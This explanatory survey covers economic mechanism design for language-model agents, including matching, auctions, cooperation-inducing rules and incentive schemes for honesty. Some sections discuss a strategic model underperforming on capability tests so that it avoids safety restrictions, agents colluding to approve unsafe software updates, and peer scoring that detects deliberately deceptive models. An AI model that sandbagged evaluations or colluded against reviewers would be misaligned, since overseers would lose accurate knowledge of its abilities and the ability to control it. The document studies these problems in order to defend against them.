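Under *deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1962, each applicant first applies to their favourite school. Each school provisionally keeps the applicant with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. This continues until nobody is rejected. Here X keeps Carla and rejects Ben. Ben then displaces Ana at Y, Ana displaces Carla at X, and Carla ends up at Z. Applying to a favourite first is safe because places are provisional, so a later applicant with higher priority still gets in. The result is *stable*, meaning that no applicant and school would both prefer each other to their current match. But Ana, who has X, and Ben, who has Y, would both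 like to swap.

Under *top trading cycles*, each applicant points to their favourite remaining school, and each school points to the remaining applicant with the highest priority. Whenever the pointers form a loop, the applicants in it get the schools they point to and leave. Here Ana points to Y, Y to Ben, Ben to X and X to Ana, so Ana and Ben both get their first choice. This rule is also strategy-proof, but the result isn't stable, because Carla wants X and has priority over Ben there.

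A third rule, *efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance*, identifies applicants who blocked somebody at a school and later lost that place. Carla did this to Ben at X. If the rule removes her application there, Ana and Ben get their first choices and Carla still gets Z. However, the rule isn't strategy-proof, because applicants can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared free negotiation between language-model agents with mechanisms that included these three. The mechanisms generally produced more stable and efficient matches than negotiation. Under both forms of deferred acceptance, the agents also reported their true preferences substantially more often than people in comparable experiments. In human experiments with ordinary deferred acceptance, usually only about 30% to 70% of participants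 report truthfully.

But the agents didn't consistently report more truthfully under top trading cycles than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, even though only top trading cycles is strategy-proof. A designer could therefore choose the efficiency-adjusted rule and rely on the agents' honesty. That would work only as long as users didn't switch to agents that lie when lying benefits the user.

Zhu and colleagues also tested deferred acceptance, with four students, four schools and about 50 simulated markets per condition. On average, agents ranked 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order, ranging from 1% for GPT-4o to 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Adding an explanation that a rejection only sends the application on to the next choice cut the average to 0.2%. Asking agents to think one rejection ahead raised it to 7.8%.

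Deferred acceptance has no obviously strategy-proof version for arbitrary priorities, but it has one for the simple priorities in this experiment. That version asks students one at a time whether a particular school is their favourite among those left. Gemini 2.0 Flash made no errors in 179 decisions and GPT-4o made none in 188. Gemma 3 27B made 3 in 210 and Claude 3.5 Haiku made 16 in 194, mostly by turning down the best school available. A wrong answer to one question isn't comparable to a misordered pair in a full ranking, so these figures don't show whether the step-by-step version works better.

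### The same auction with two different models

The choice of model can matter as much as the rules. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 second-price auctions with each of two Llama models. Each auction had three agents, with values such as 40, 65 and 90. The agent with the highest value won in all 60 auctions. The winning bid exactly matched the bidder's true value in all 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout, but in only 1 of 30 with Llama 3.1 8B, whose winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

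Those errors were harmless because the rival valued the item at 65, and any bid above 65 leads to the same result. But if the rival had valued it at 80 and bid truthfully, an agent that bid 75 would have lost an item it valued at 90. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that an operator who monitors only efficiency wouldn't notice the difference between the two models. Replacing one with the other could therefore change how agents respond to incentives without that operator noticing.

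The test is small, and it scored only winning bids, although the runner-up's bid sets the price. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time, so the test doesn't show whether it would be truthful with other values. Counting only exact matches also makes Llama 3.1 8B look worse than it was, because its winning bids averaged less than 1 below the true value.

Measurement errors can also look like irrational bids. In the first run, Albayaydh and Zhao's software read the first number in each response as the bid. When Llama 4 Scout wrote out numbered reasoning steps, the software recorded a step number as its bid, which made the model seem less truthful than it was. The researchers disclosed the error, corrected it and repeated the run. Zhu and colleagues report that an early version of their analysis attributed clock exits to the wrong agents, which made the newer models' errors look about ten times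 as large as they were.

### Understanding, recitation and copying

In a strategy-proof mechanism, the best report is the agent's true value or ranking, which the prompt already contains. An agent can therefore give the best report without understanding incentives, either by copying from the prompt or by reciting a memorized textbook answer. Llama 4 Scout's perfect score is consistent with either. To test for an understanding of incentives, an experiment has to change the situation so that copying or reciting gives the wrong answer.

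Changing the payment rule can test whether an agent is only copying its value into its bid, because an agent that does this in a first-price auction gains nothing. GPT-5-mini passed, with bids within 0.1% of the equilibrium. GPT-4o failed because it used nearly the same plan under all three payment rules. But the first-price formula is also in textbooks, so the test is better at ruling out copying than at ruling out recitation of a known formula.

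In the matching experiments, agents that understood their incentives would have a reason to be more honest under top trading cycles than under the efficiency-adjusted rule. Hoshino and colleagues didn't consistently find this difference, which suggests that some of the honesty comes from agents repeating the ranking in their prompt.

Auctions with a *common value* are harder for a model to solve from memory. The item is worth the same to everyone, but each agent sees only a noisy estimate of that value. The agent with the highest estimate has probably overestimated, so an agent that bids its estimate tends to overpay when it wins. Shah and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's error rose to 30% in first-price auctions of this kind and 15% in second-price ones, based on 30 bids each. People's errors were larger, at 48% and 18%.

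The most direct test of recitation keeps the auction the same and changes its description. Zhu and colleagues first gave GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the standard rules. The average error was only 3 cents, and many of the models' plans included a formal argument for bidding the true value. The experimenters then removed the words "second-highest bid". They instead called the highest rival bid the "price to win" and explained that an agent that bid more would win and pay that price.

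GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still made no errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from 12 cents to $2.24. Claude Sonnet 5 had always bid the item's exact value, but its average error rose to $8.70 because it often mistook the auction for a first-price one. It then correctly worked out the best bid for that kind of auction, which is two-thirds of the item's value with three bidders, and bid $20 for an item worth $30. An operator who rewrites the rules in friendlier language could cause the same failure, and would not notice it if they tested only the original wording.

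## Which rules lead agents with different aims to cooperate?

In auctions and votes, the designer writes all the rules. Agents also meet in situations that nobody designed, where each can gain at the others' expense. A designer can't replace such a situation but may be able to add to it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four additions: contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation. None of them requires an agent to pursue any interests but its own user's.

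Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents run jobs on the same computing cluster. Each can keep to its share of the machines (cooperate) or take more (defect). The table lists Ana's gain first and Ben's second.

| | Ben's agent cooperates | Ben's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent cooperates | $3, $3 | $0, $5 |
| Ana's agent defects | $5, $0 | $1, $1 |

Ana gains more if her agent defects, whatever Ben's agent does. She gets $5 instead of $3 if Ben's agent cooperates, and $1 instead of $0 if it defects. The same is true for Ben. Both agents therefore defect and each user gets $1, although each would have gotten $3 if both agents had cooperated. Game theorists call this the *prisoner's dilemma*.

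### Contracts

Now suppose both agents sign a contract under which an agent that defects alone pays the other $3.

| | Ben's agent cooperates | Ben's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent cooperates | $3, $3 | $3, $2 |
| Ana's agent defects | $2, $3 | $1, $1 |

Cooperating earns Ana $3 whatever Ben's agent does, while defecting earns her $2 or $1. Any payment above $2 would also make cooperating the better choice. Signing is worthwhile because each user gets $3 with the contract and $1 without it. If both agents understand the contract, neither has to pay.

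Somebody must be able to observe what the agents did and collect the money. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests ways of doing this in a board game between two copies of the same language model. Each agent crosses a board of mostly red and blue squares and pays a chip of the matching color for every move. One starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each leftover chip is worth 5. An agent can promise to pay for some of its partner's moves, but without a contract it can break that promise.

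In one version, a judge model turned the negotiated deal into a list of squares and who would pay for them, and software then moved the chips. An agent that couldn't pay scored zero. In another, the judge reread the whole negotiation at each turn and decided whether the deal covered the proposed move. Using a judge saves the agents from writing formal terms, but the outcome then depends on how the judge interprets vague ones.

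A third version let agents promise each other points for reaching the goal. Suppose Red can finish alone with 70 points, while Blue needs help and would otherwise score 0. If Red spends 10 points on two of Blue's moves, Red ends with 60 and Blue with 80. Red has no reason to do this without something in return, but if Blue must give Red 15 points on finishing, Red ends with 75 and Blue with 65. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts negotiated by the agents can produce more cooperation than ordinary trading.

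### Mediators

A *mediator* is a third party to which agents can delegate their decisions. Suppose the cluster's scheduling software offers to act for either agent and publishes its plan in advance. It will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, but if only one does, it will defect on that agent's behalf. The table shows Ana's gain.

| | Ben's agent delegates | Ben's agent cooperates | Ben's agent defects |
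|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent delegates | $3 | $5 | $1 |
| Ana's agent cooperates | $0 | $3 | $0 |
| Ana's agent defects | $1 | $5 | $1 |

In every column, delegating is at least as good as the alternatives. If both agents delegate, each user gets $3. The mediator needs no money and no power over agents that don't delegate. But it must know who has delegated before it acts, and the agents must trust it to follow its published plan.

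### Repetition and reputation

Agents that expect to meet again may cooperate without a contract or a mediator. Suppose that after each round there is an 80% chance of another, so the agents expect five rounds on average. Each agent cooperates until the other defects, and from then on it always defects. Continued cooperation earns Ana $3 a round, or $15 on average. If her agent defects in the first round, she gets $5 in that round and $1 in each later round. Since she can expect four later rounds, her average total is $9.

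More generally, let δ be the probability of another round. Cooperation is a best choice if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ ½. The agents must not know which round is the last. If they did, they would defect in it. A threat to defect in the last round would then have no force in the round before, and cooperation would unravel back to the start.

In a *reputation* system, agents change partners every round but can see each new partner's record. The same calculation applies if future partners punish a defection as reliably as the victim would. But punishing a defector can spoil the punisher's own record. Suppose agents defect against anyone who has ever defected, and Ana's agent meets one that has. Each expects the other to defect, so Ana's agent defects too, and its later partners then defect against it.

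- If Ana's agent defects, she gets $1 now and $1 in each later round, because its own record is now bad. Her total is $5 on average.
- If it cooperates, she gets nothing now but $3 in each later round with an honest partner, or $12 on average.

Ana's agent would therefore rather not punish the cheat, so the threat of punishment is not credible. Recording whom an agent was facing when it defected solves this problem. Future partners can then excuse a defection against a cheat, so Ana's agent expects $1 + $12 = $13 from punishing.

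Both mechanisms depend on agents having lasting identities. Wyse and colleagues point out that people can start and terminate AI agents at will, so an agent may not have a stable reputation to protect. An agent that cheats can escape its bad record if it can return under a new name.

### What the theory guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues unified known results about these mechanisms in one theorem. Take any game with a finite number of actions, a Nash equilibrium s* (an equilibrium in the ordinary sense) and a combination of actions a that gives every participant i a higher payoff:

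uᵢ(a) > uᵢ(s*).

Then under each of the four mechanisms, some equilibrium gives the participants the same payoffs as a. For repetition and reputation, this holds only if another round is sufficiently likely. In the cluster example, s* is mutual defection and a is mutual cooperation.

The equilibrium is also *subgame perfect*, meaning that each strategy remains a best reply after any sequence of past moves, so no agent relies on a threat that would leave it worse off if carried out. For reputation, this requires complete records that also cover partners and partners' partners. If agents see only a new partner's own past rounds, the proof establishes only a Nash equilibrium, which may rely on threats that agents would not carry out.

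The proof uses s* as a fallback. Under repetition, every agent plays its part in a as long as everyone else has done so, and otherwise switches to s*. Because s* is an equilibrium, no agent gains by refusing to carry out this punishment. Under a contract, every participant that plays its part in a collects a large sum M from each other participant. These payments cancel out if everyone complies. The contract between Ana's and Ben's agents is the case with two participants and M = 3.

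The mechanisms need different things from the designer.

| Mechanism | What someone must enforce | What someone must know |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | payments that depend on actions | what each participant did |
| Mediators | the mediator's published plan | who has delegated |
| Repetition | nothing | the partner's identity and past actions |
| Reputation | nothing, if the records are reliable | a new partner's record, and whom it was facing |

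### An experiment with six models

Tewolde and colleagues tested all four mechanisms with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models played a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs and three other games. The researchers told each agent to maximize its own points. They didn't name the games in the prompts, to make it harder for the models to recite known strategies. Every combination of models played three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in total.

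- *Public goods:* Each of three agents keeps one unit or pays it into a pot. The experimenters increase the pot by half and divide it equally.
- *Traveler's dilemma:* Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the cheaper seller also takes 2 from the other.
- *Trust game:* One agent decides whether to invest more with another, which decides whether to share the returns.

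The score for each game is the published average payoff, rescaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Mediators | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
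| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. All the mechanisms helped, but most of the lead contracts had over mediators came from the public goods game. The two were nearly tied in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition did best in the trust game. A designer should therefore choose a mechanism to suit the situation rather than by its overall ranking.

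The agents also divided the gains unevenly, which the averages don't show. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored only 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice in these games. A user might not want such an agent to represent them, even if the group does well.

Reputation did worst, and richer records made it do even worse, although theory favors richer records. The agents did punish defection, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they didn't reward cooperation, and they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler records, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% lowered the score from 0.54 to 0.32, although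 a longer future should make cooperation more attractive. The records showed at most 3 past rounds, so the theorem's strongest guarantee, which needs complete records, didn't apply.

### What happens when users switch models

Users may abandon models that earn them little. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of the six models. Over 1,000 steps, each model's share grew or shrank according to how much it earned against the current mix.

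| Mechanism | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediators | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. Mechanisms made defecting less profitable, so selection favored models that cooperated. Selection also removed the gap between mediators and contracts, which existed largely because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. The test didn't cover reputation, because partners change every round under that mechanism.

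This is encouraging, but users in the simulation could choose only among six existing models and couldn't train a new agent to exploit the mechanism. A longer test with the same models wouldn't reveal that risk either.

Tewolde warns in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the experiment compared particular implementations, not whole families of mechanisms. For example, the agents had no way to agree on how to interpret one another's records, so a reputation system with an explicit shared norm might do much better.

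### Why agents may miss a cooperative equilibrium

The theorem guarantees that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. If Ben's agent always defects, Ana's agent can't gain by cooperating, however many rounds they play. Under the mediator's plan, Ana's agent also does no better by delegating to the mediator than by defecting if Ben's agent defects.

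A designer can break this tie by promising one cent to any agent that delegates alone. Delegating is then strictly better in every column of the mediator's table, and if both agents delegate, the designer pays nothing. Madmon and Tennenholtz describe a general technique of this kind in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*. It works as long as the agents believe the designer would pay.

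The difficulty with contracts is agreeing on one. Once both agents have signed the $3 contract, each does best by cooperating whatever the other does, but they might have proposed different contracts. In *CoopEval*, every agent proposed a contract or a mediator, all the agents voted on the proposals, and only the winner took effect. In most of the games, at least one proposal had every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time. But the proposals varied in quality. In the trust game, only 50% to 67% of most models' contracts would have made cooperation an equilibrium, compared with 83% of Claude's.

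An agent can also recognise its best choice and not take it. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was best, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

Temporary rewards may be enough to get agents that learn by trial and error to cooperate. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) added a planner that observed such agents and gave them extra rewards or penalties, based on predictions of how each would change what the agents learned next. Agents that would otherwise have learned to defect came to cooperate. In some games they kept cooperating after Baumann switched the planner off, while in others they still needed rewards or penalties, though smaller ones over time.

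Another approach is to tell agents how similarly they make decisions. If Ana's agent expects Ben's to choose whatever it chooses, it is effectively choosing between $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. Tewolde reports that language models generally cooperate more when told that they are similar, but that a random similarity score has about the same effect as one from a meaningful test. An agent that believes a false score could easily cooperate with one that defects.

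### What AI mediators control and what they must know

Many AI mediators have less control than the cluster's scheduler, and some can only send messages. Those mediators can't solve the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting remains the best choice whatever the mediator says, but they can point out deals that the parties have overlooked. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) found that AI mediators suggested trade-offs about five times as often as human mediators in disputes between buyers and sellers. When there was much to gain from such trade-offs, sellers also did better with an AI mediator, though the evidence for this is modest (p = 0.04).

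A mediator's messages can also steer participants towards a worse equilibrium. *The power of mediators* (2025) proves that in *valid utility games*, even a malicious mediator can't bring the total value in equilibrium below half of the best possible. These games include situations where each additional user of a resource adds less value than the one before.

Other mediators propose deals that the agents may refuse. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents that exchange resources they value differently. When GPT-6 Sol agents negotiated directly, they achieved 98% of the possible gains if each knew only how the other ranked the resources, but 91% if each knew the other's exact values. With exact values, they made more counteroffers that raised their own gain but lowered the total. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did better with exact values, achieving 86%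 of the possible gains instead of 72%.

In this experiment, a mediator that was given everyone's exact values and aimed for the greatest total gain came close to the maximum, even though both agents had to accept its proposals. It could use the values to find good trades without giving either agent a reason to demand more. But a real mediator would have to ask for the values, and the agents might lie. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem then limits what the mediator can achieve if trade is voluntary and nobody provides a subsidy.

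*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) simulates a mediator that drafts compromise texts and brings groups to agreement in fewer rounds. The simulation doesn't include participants who misreport what they want, so the paper also leaves that problem open.

Madmon and Tennenholtz propose that mediators intervene earlier, when users choose which agents to deploy. In their example, two users each choose a strong or a cheap model for a negotiation, and the second user can add a tool that looks up market prices.

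| Choices | First user's gain | Second user's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap models, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Strong models, without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Cheap models, without the tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

The first row is the only equilibrium, although both users would prefer the second row. If the platform bans the tool, the third row becomes the equilibrium. The total rises, but the second user loses slightly.

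They also calculated what a platform could achieve with 13 real models, using records of how each pair had bargained. If the platform allowed only Gemini models, the total gain in equilibrium would rise by about 11%, but it would also have to exclude one outdated Gemini model to avoid a second equilibrium that is worse than no restriction. If the platform instead recommended pairs of models and gave users vouchers when both complied, the total would rise by about 30%. The vouchers would cost about 10% of the original total.

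These figures are predictions about users who choose their best replies, and no platform has tested them. They also assume the platform knows how well each model bargains against every other, which it would have to measure again whenever a new model appeared.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

The theorem covers only the participants' payoffs. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents set prices for rival shops, and cooperating means charging a high price. The payoffs could be the same as in the cluster example, but the contract under which a lone defector pays $3 would now be a cartel agreement. It would raise the shops' combined gain from $2 to $6, but their customers might lose more than that extra $4.

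Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion of this kind. An operator that enforces contracts or runs a mediator can refuse to support harmful agreements if it can recognise them. Collusion through repeated interaction is harder to control because the agents need no outside help. Hiding identities or past actions would make it harder for agents to punish price cuts, but it would also prevent the cluster's users from punishing agents that take too many machines.

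An intervention meant to help the participants can harm outsiders. If a platform bans the market-price tool, the tool's maker loses business. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest including such parties in the model, so that the mediator considers their losses when choosing what to allow.

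## Can agents be made honest when neither their aims nor their abilities are known?

A truthful auction doesn't protect Ben if his agent wants to win at any price. People who deploy an agent may also not know what it can do. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study what a designer can still achieve when an agent's aims and abilities are both hidden.

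In this framework, an agent's type consists of its preferences, the actions it can take and the information it can obtain. The designer gets a report of the agent's type, which can be an answer to a question, a test score or the agent's behavior during a trial period. The designer then sets a reward for each action, and the reward may depend on the report. The agent maximizes its own payoff plus the reward, so the designer can ban an action by giving it a reward of minus infinity.

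Carla's agent can claim any value for a slot, but it has less freedom to lie about its abilities. An agent can hide an ability by leaving unsolved a problem it could solve, but it can't fake an ability on a test that requires the solution.

### Honesty and obedience

The agent acts after it reports, so the designer needs obedience as well as honesty. Bergemann and colleagues extend the revelation principle to this case, so the designer can consider only direct mechanisms in which each agent reports its type truthfully, receives a plan for everything it might observe later, and follows the plan. No agent gains by lying, disobeying or doing both. The designer must check the combination separately, because an agent could pose as a weaker one to get looser terms and then use abilities that the weaker one lacks.

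The classical proof needs only one extra step, a check that any lie the agent can tell under the direct mechanism was also possible under the original one. This holds as long as a more able agent could send every message that a less able one could under the original mechanism.

Rewards can't enforce some plans. Suppose an agent should run a thorough check if it notices an anomaly and a quick check otherwise. The designer can't see the anomaly, so rewards can depend only on which check the agent runs. If the agent prefers the thorough check by 3 points after an anomaly and by 1 point otherwise, a bonus of 2 for the quick check produces the right behavior. If it instead prefers the thorough check by 1 point after an anomaly and by 3 otherwise, no bonus works, because the bonus would have to be at least 3 to get a quick check when there is no anomaly and at most 1 to get a thorough check when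 there is one.

Bergemann and colleagues turn this into a general test. They arrange any of the agent's possible observations in a circle and have the agent respond to each with the action planned for the next. If this raises the agent's total payoff, no rewards can support the plan. In this example, the circle has two observations, and swapping the checks raises the total from 1 to 3.

A similar test applies to types. The test covers circles of types in which each type takes the terms meant for the next, but only where it could pass for that type. The designer can enforce a plan with rewards for actions if and only if the plan passes both tests. If no two types can pass for each other, there are no such circles, and a large enough bonus for proven ability makes agents report honestly. Aims are harder to elicit than abilities because agents with the same abilities but different aims can pass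 for each other.

### How much freedom to give an agent

Permissions are a simple kind of reward schedule: they allow some actions and ban the rest. Suppose an agent decides how much to spend on a job. The right amount θ, in thousands of dollars, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agent will learn it. The agent wants to spend b more than θ. The user's loss is the squared difference between the amount spent and θ.

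Under a spending cap m, the agent spends θ + b if the cap allows it and m otherwise. If b is 0.25 and the cap is 0.75, the agent overspends by 0.25 on every job with θ below 0.5. On the larger jobs it spends 0.75, which is too much for some and too little for others, but right on average.

A small change in the cap affects only the jobs where the cap binds, which are those with θ between m − b and 1. The best cap equals the average θ of those jobs:

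m = (m − b + 1)/2, so m = 1 − b.

With b = 0.25, the best cap is therefore 0.75. It lowers the average loss from 0.0625 to 0.0417. Spending a fixed 0.5 on every job, without using the agent's knowledge, would give an average loss of 0.0833. The formula holds as long as b is at most 0.5. Above that, the agent is too biased for its knowledge to be useful under a cap.

### When testing abilities helps

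Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of agent. The more able kind can handle spending up to 1, and the less able kind only up to 0.9. One kind overshoots by 0.1 and the other by 0.4, so their ideal caps are 0.9 and 0.6. The designer can run a test and base the cap on the score.

| | Ideal cap, less able agent | Ideal cap, more able agent | Best caps with a test | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
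| The more able agent is less biased | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.042 |
| The more able agent is more biased | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.71 for both | 0.047 |

In the first case, an agent with a high score gets a looser cap, so the more able agent has no reason to hold back, and the less able one can't get the high score. The designer does as well as if it knew both types from the start. In the second case, the ideal caps would give more freedom to agents that score low, so the more able agent would score low on purpose. The designer can't do better than a single cap of 0.71, which it could have set without a test.

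Bergemann and colleagues prove this for a continuous range of abilities. Testing achieves the full-information result exactly when the ideal cap never falls as ability rises. If bias rises with ability across the whole range, testing adds nothing. If agents of intermediate ability are the most biased, the designer gives some of them a common cap and loosens it for those that prove they are more able.

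These results cover only rules that cap spending, and more complicated permissions can sometimes do slightly better. The results also assume that the designer cannot pay bonuses. If the designer could pay the more able agent enough for a high score, that agent would accept the tighter cap.

The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tie a model's safeguards to its results on capability tests. If a high score means tighter restrictions on the model itself, such a policy resembles the second case and gives a strategic model no reason to show what it can do. The policy may still work in practice, because many models don't choose their scores strategically.

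Evidence about an agent's aims that doesn't depend on its cooperation would remove the problem. If researchers could read the agent's bias from the model's internals, the designer could set the cap to match, at 0.6 or 0.9. Bergemann and colleagues find that knowing the bias and training the agent better reinforce each other, because a better-aligned agent gets more freedom, which makes it more important that the designer has judged the agent correctly.

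### Scoring reports against each other

With two or more agents, the designer can use what each one knows about the others. Suppose two agents review a software update, which is safe half the time. If it is safe, neither finds a flaw. If it is unsafe, exactly one of them finds the flaw, and it is equally likely to be either agent. An agent that finds nothing is type H, and one that finds the flaw is type L. The user wants both agents to approve safe updates and reject unsafe ones, but each agent always wants to approve.

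An agent of type H believes the other is H with probability 2/3, and an agent of type L is certain that the other is H. The designer knows this, so it can turn each agent's report into a prediction of the other's report and pay the agent according to the prediction's accuracy. This *peer scoring* doesn't require anyone to know whether the update is safe. A report's score is 2p minus the sum of the squares of the predicted probabilities of H and L, where p is the predicted probability of what the other agent actually reports.

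| | The other agent reports H | The other agent reports L |
|---|---|---|
| Report H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Report L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent of type H expects ⅔ × 7/9 + ⅓ × 1/9 = 5/9 from telling the truth and ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 1 = 1/3 from lying. An agent of type L expects 1 from telling the truth and 7/9 from lying. Either type therefore expects 2/9 more from telling the truth.

The designer then tells both agents to approve if both reported H, and to reject otherwise. It bans every other action and subtracts each agent's gain from approving from that agent's reward. Only the score now affects what the agents report, so both are honest and the user gets the right decision every time.

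Agents of different types may also value the same outcome differently. An agent can then gain from lying by an amount the designer can't subtract exactly, so the designer multiplies the scores by a large number Λ. If an agent can gain at most M by lying, and δ is the smallest expected loss of score from a lie, then Λ = M/δ is enough. In the example δ is 2/9, so a lie worth 10 requires a Λ of 45. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, with large enough rewards, the designer can secure any feasible plan whenever different types hold different beliefs about the other agents.

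Peer scoring goes back to Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean, who showed in 1988 how a seller can exploit correlation between bidders' values. Each bid comes with a side bet on the rivals' bids, with terms that are unfavorable to anyone who misreports. In many cases this lets the seller capture the entire gain from the sale. Dražen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" of 2004 applied peer scoring to opinions. People give their own answer and predict everyone else's, and an answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted.

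### Peer scoring with language models

A designer rarely knows what one language model's answer implies about another's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a third model, the *expert*, to estimate it. Several participant models answer a question, and the expert estimates the probability of participant B's answer before and after reading participant A's. A's score is

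log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer).

If A's answer raises the probability from 10% to 40%, A scores log 4, or about 1.39. If it lowers the probability to 5%, A scores −0.69. The procedure repeats this for every pair of participants. An informative answer should score well even when the other participant is wrong, because someone who has solved a problem can often guess what mistakes others will make.

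To test whether such scores can train a model to be truthful, Qiu and colleagues first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer score in each of 120,000 pairs. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a judge model with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

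Peer scoring also beat judging at telling honest models from deceptive ones when the models were much larger than the one evaluating them. Judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer scoring still worked when the size difference was 100-fold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on what it reads because it can't work out the answer alone. An honest answer would then help its predictions more, and a deceptive one would hurt them more.

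The same dependence on size makes the method fail with stronger experts. The table shows the correlation between a response's score and whether it was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer scoring | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
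| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, so the signs and the ranking matter more here than the exact values. With the largest expert, correct responses scored worse than incorrect ones. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by trying several on questions with known answers. The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method therefore seems most useful for technical problems, where somebody can usually check a sample of the answers. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

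### Learning what agents believe

Qiu and colleagues' strongest guarantee assumes that participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. They also prove an approximate version for cases where their beliefs differ, but it requires many participants and experts drawn from the same population. A handful of models from two or three companies may not meet that requirement.

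In *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) let the designer learn the relation from the agents' reports. A badly chosen payment rule encourages agents to lie, which corrupts the data the designer learns from. To prevent this, their mechanism keeps a range of possible relations and, in each round, sets payments that make honesty the best choice for every relation in the range. As reports come in, it narrows the range and lowers the payments.

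With high probability, the agents stay honest throughout. For N agents and T tasks, the extra loss from not knowing the relation in advance grows roughly in proportion to N√T, and no adaptive mechanism can do better in general. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the extra loss with ten agents is 1,000 over 10,000 tasks (0.1 per task) and 10,000 over a million tasks (0.01 per task).

So the designer doesn't always have to know the agents' beliefs, but Han and colleagues need other assumptions. They assume that agents care only about the reward in the current round. An agent that planned ahead might lie now to distort what the designer learns. They also assume that the agents' skills stay the same, so an update to one of the models could make the estimates wrong. Finally, they assume that the agents have no stake in how the designer uses their reports, unlike the two reviewers, who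 always want to approve.

### Agents that lie together

Honest reporting is an equilibrium in the software example, but so is random reporting. Suppose both agents ignore the update and report H with probability 5/6. Each then expects a score of 2/3 whichever report it makes, so neither gains by changing. Honest agents also average 2/3, since ¾ × 5/9 + ¼ × 1 = 2/3. The agents therefore score just as well without looking at the code, but they approve 69% of safe and unsafe updates alike.

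Agents that can trust each other score even higher. If both always report H, both approve everything and each scores 7/9. Either could then gain by switching to L, so something must keep both to the agreement. Two copies of one model trained on their combined score wouldn't need an agreement, because training would favor the pair of reports with the highest total.

Bergemann and colleagues require only that honesty be an equilibrium and leave collusion to later work. Qiu and colleagues' scoring rule is better in this respect because, when agents have shared beliefs, no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher payoff than the honest one.

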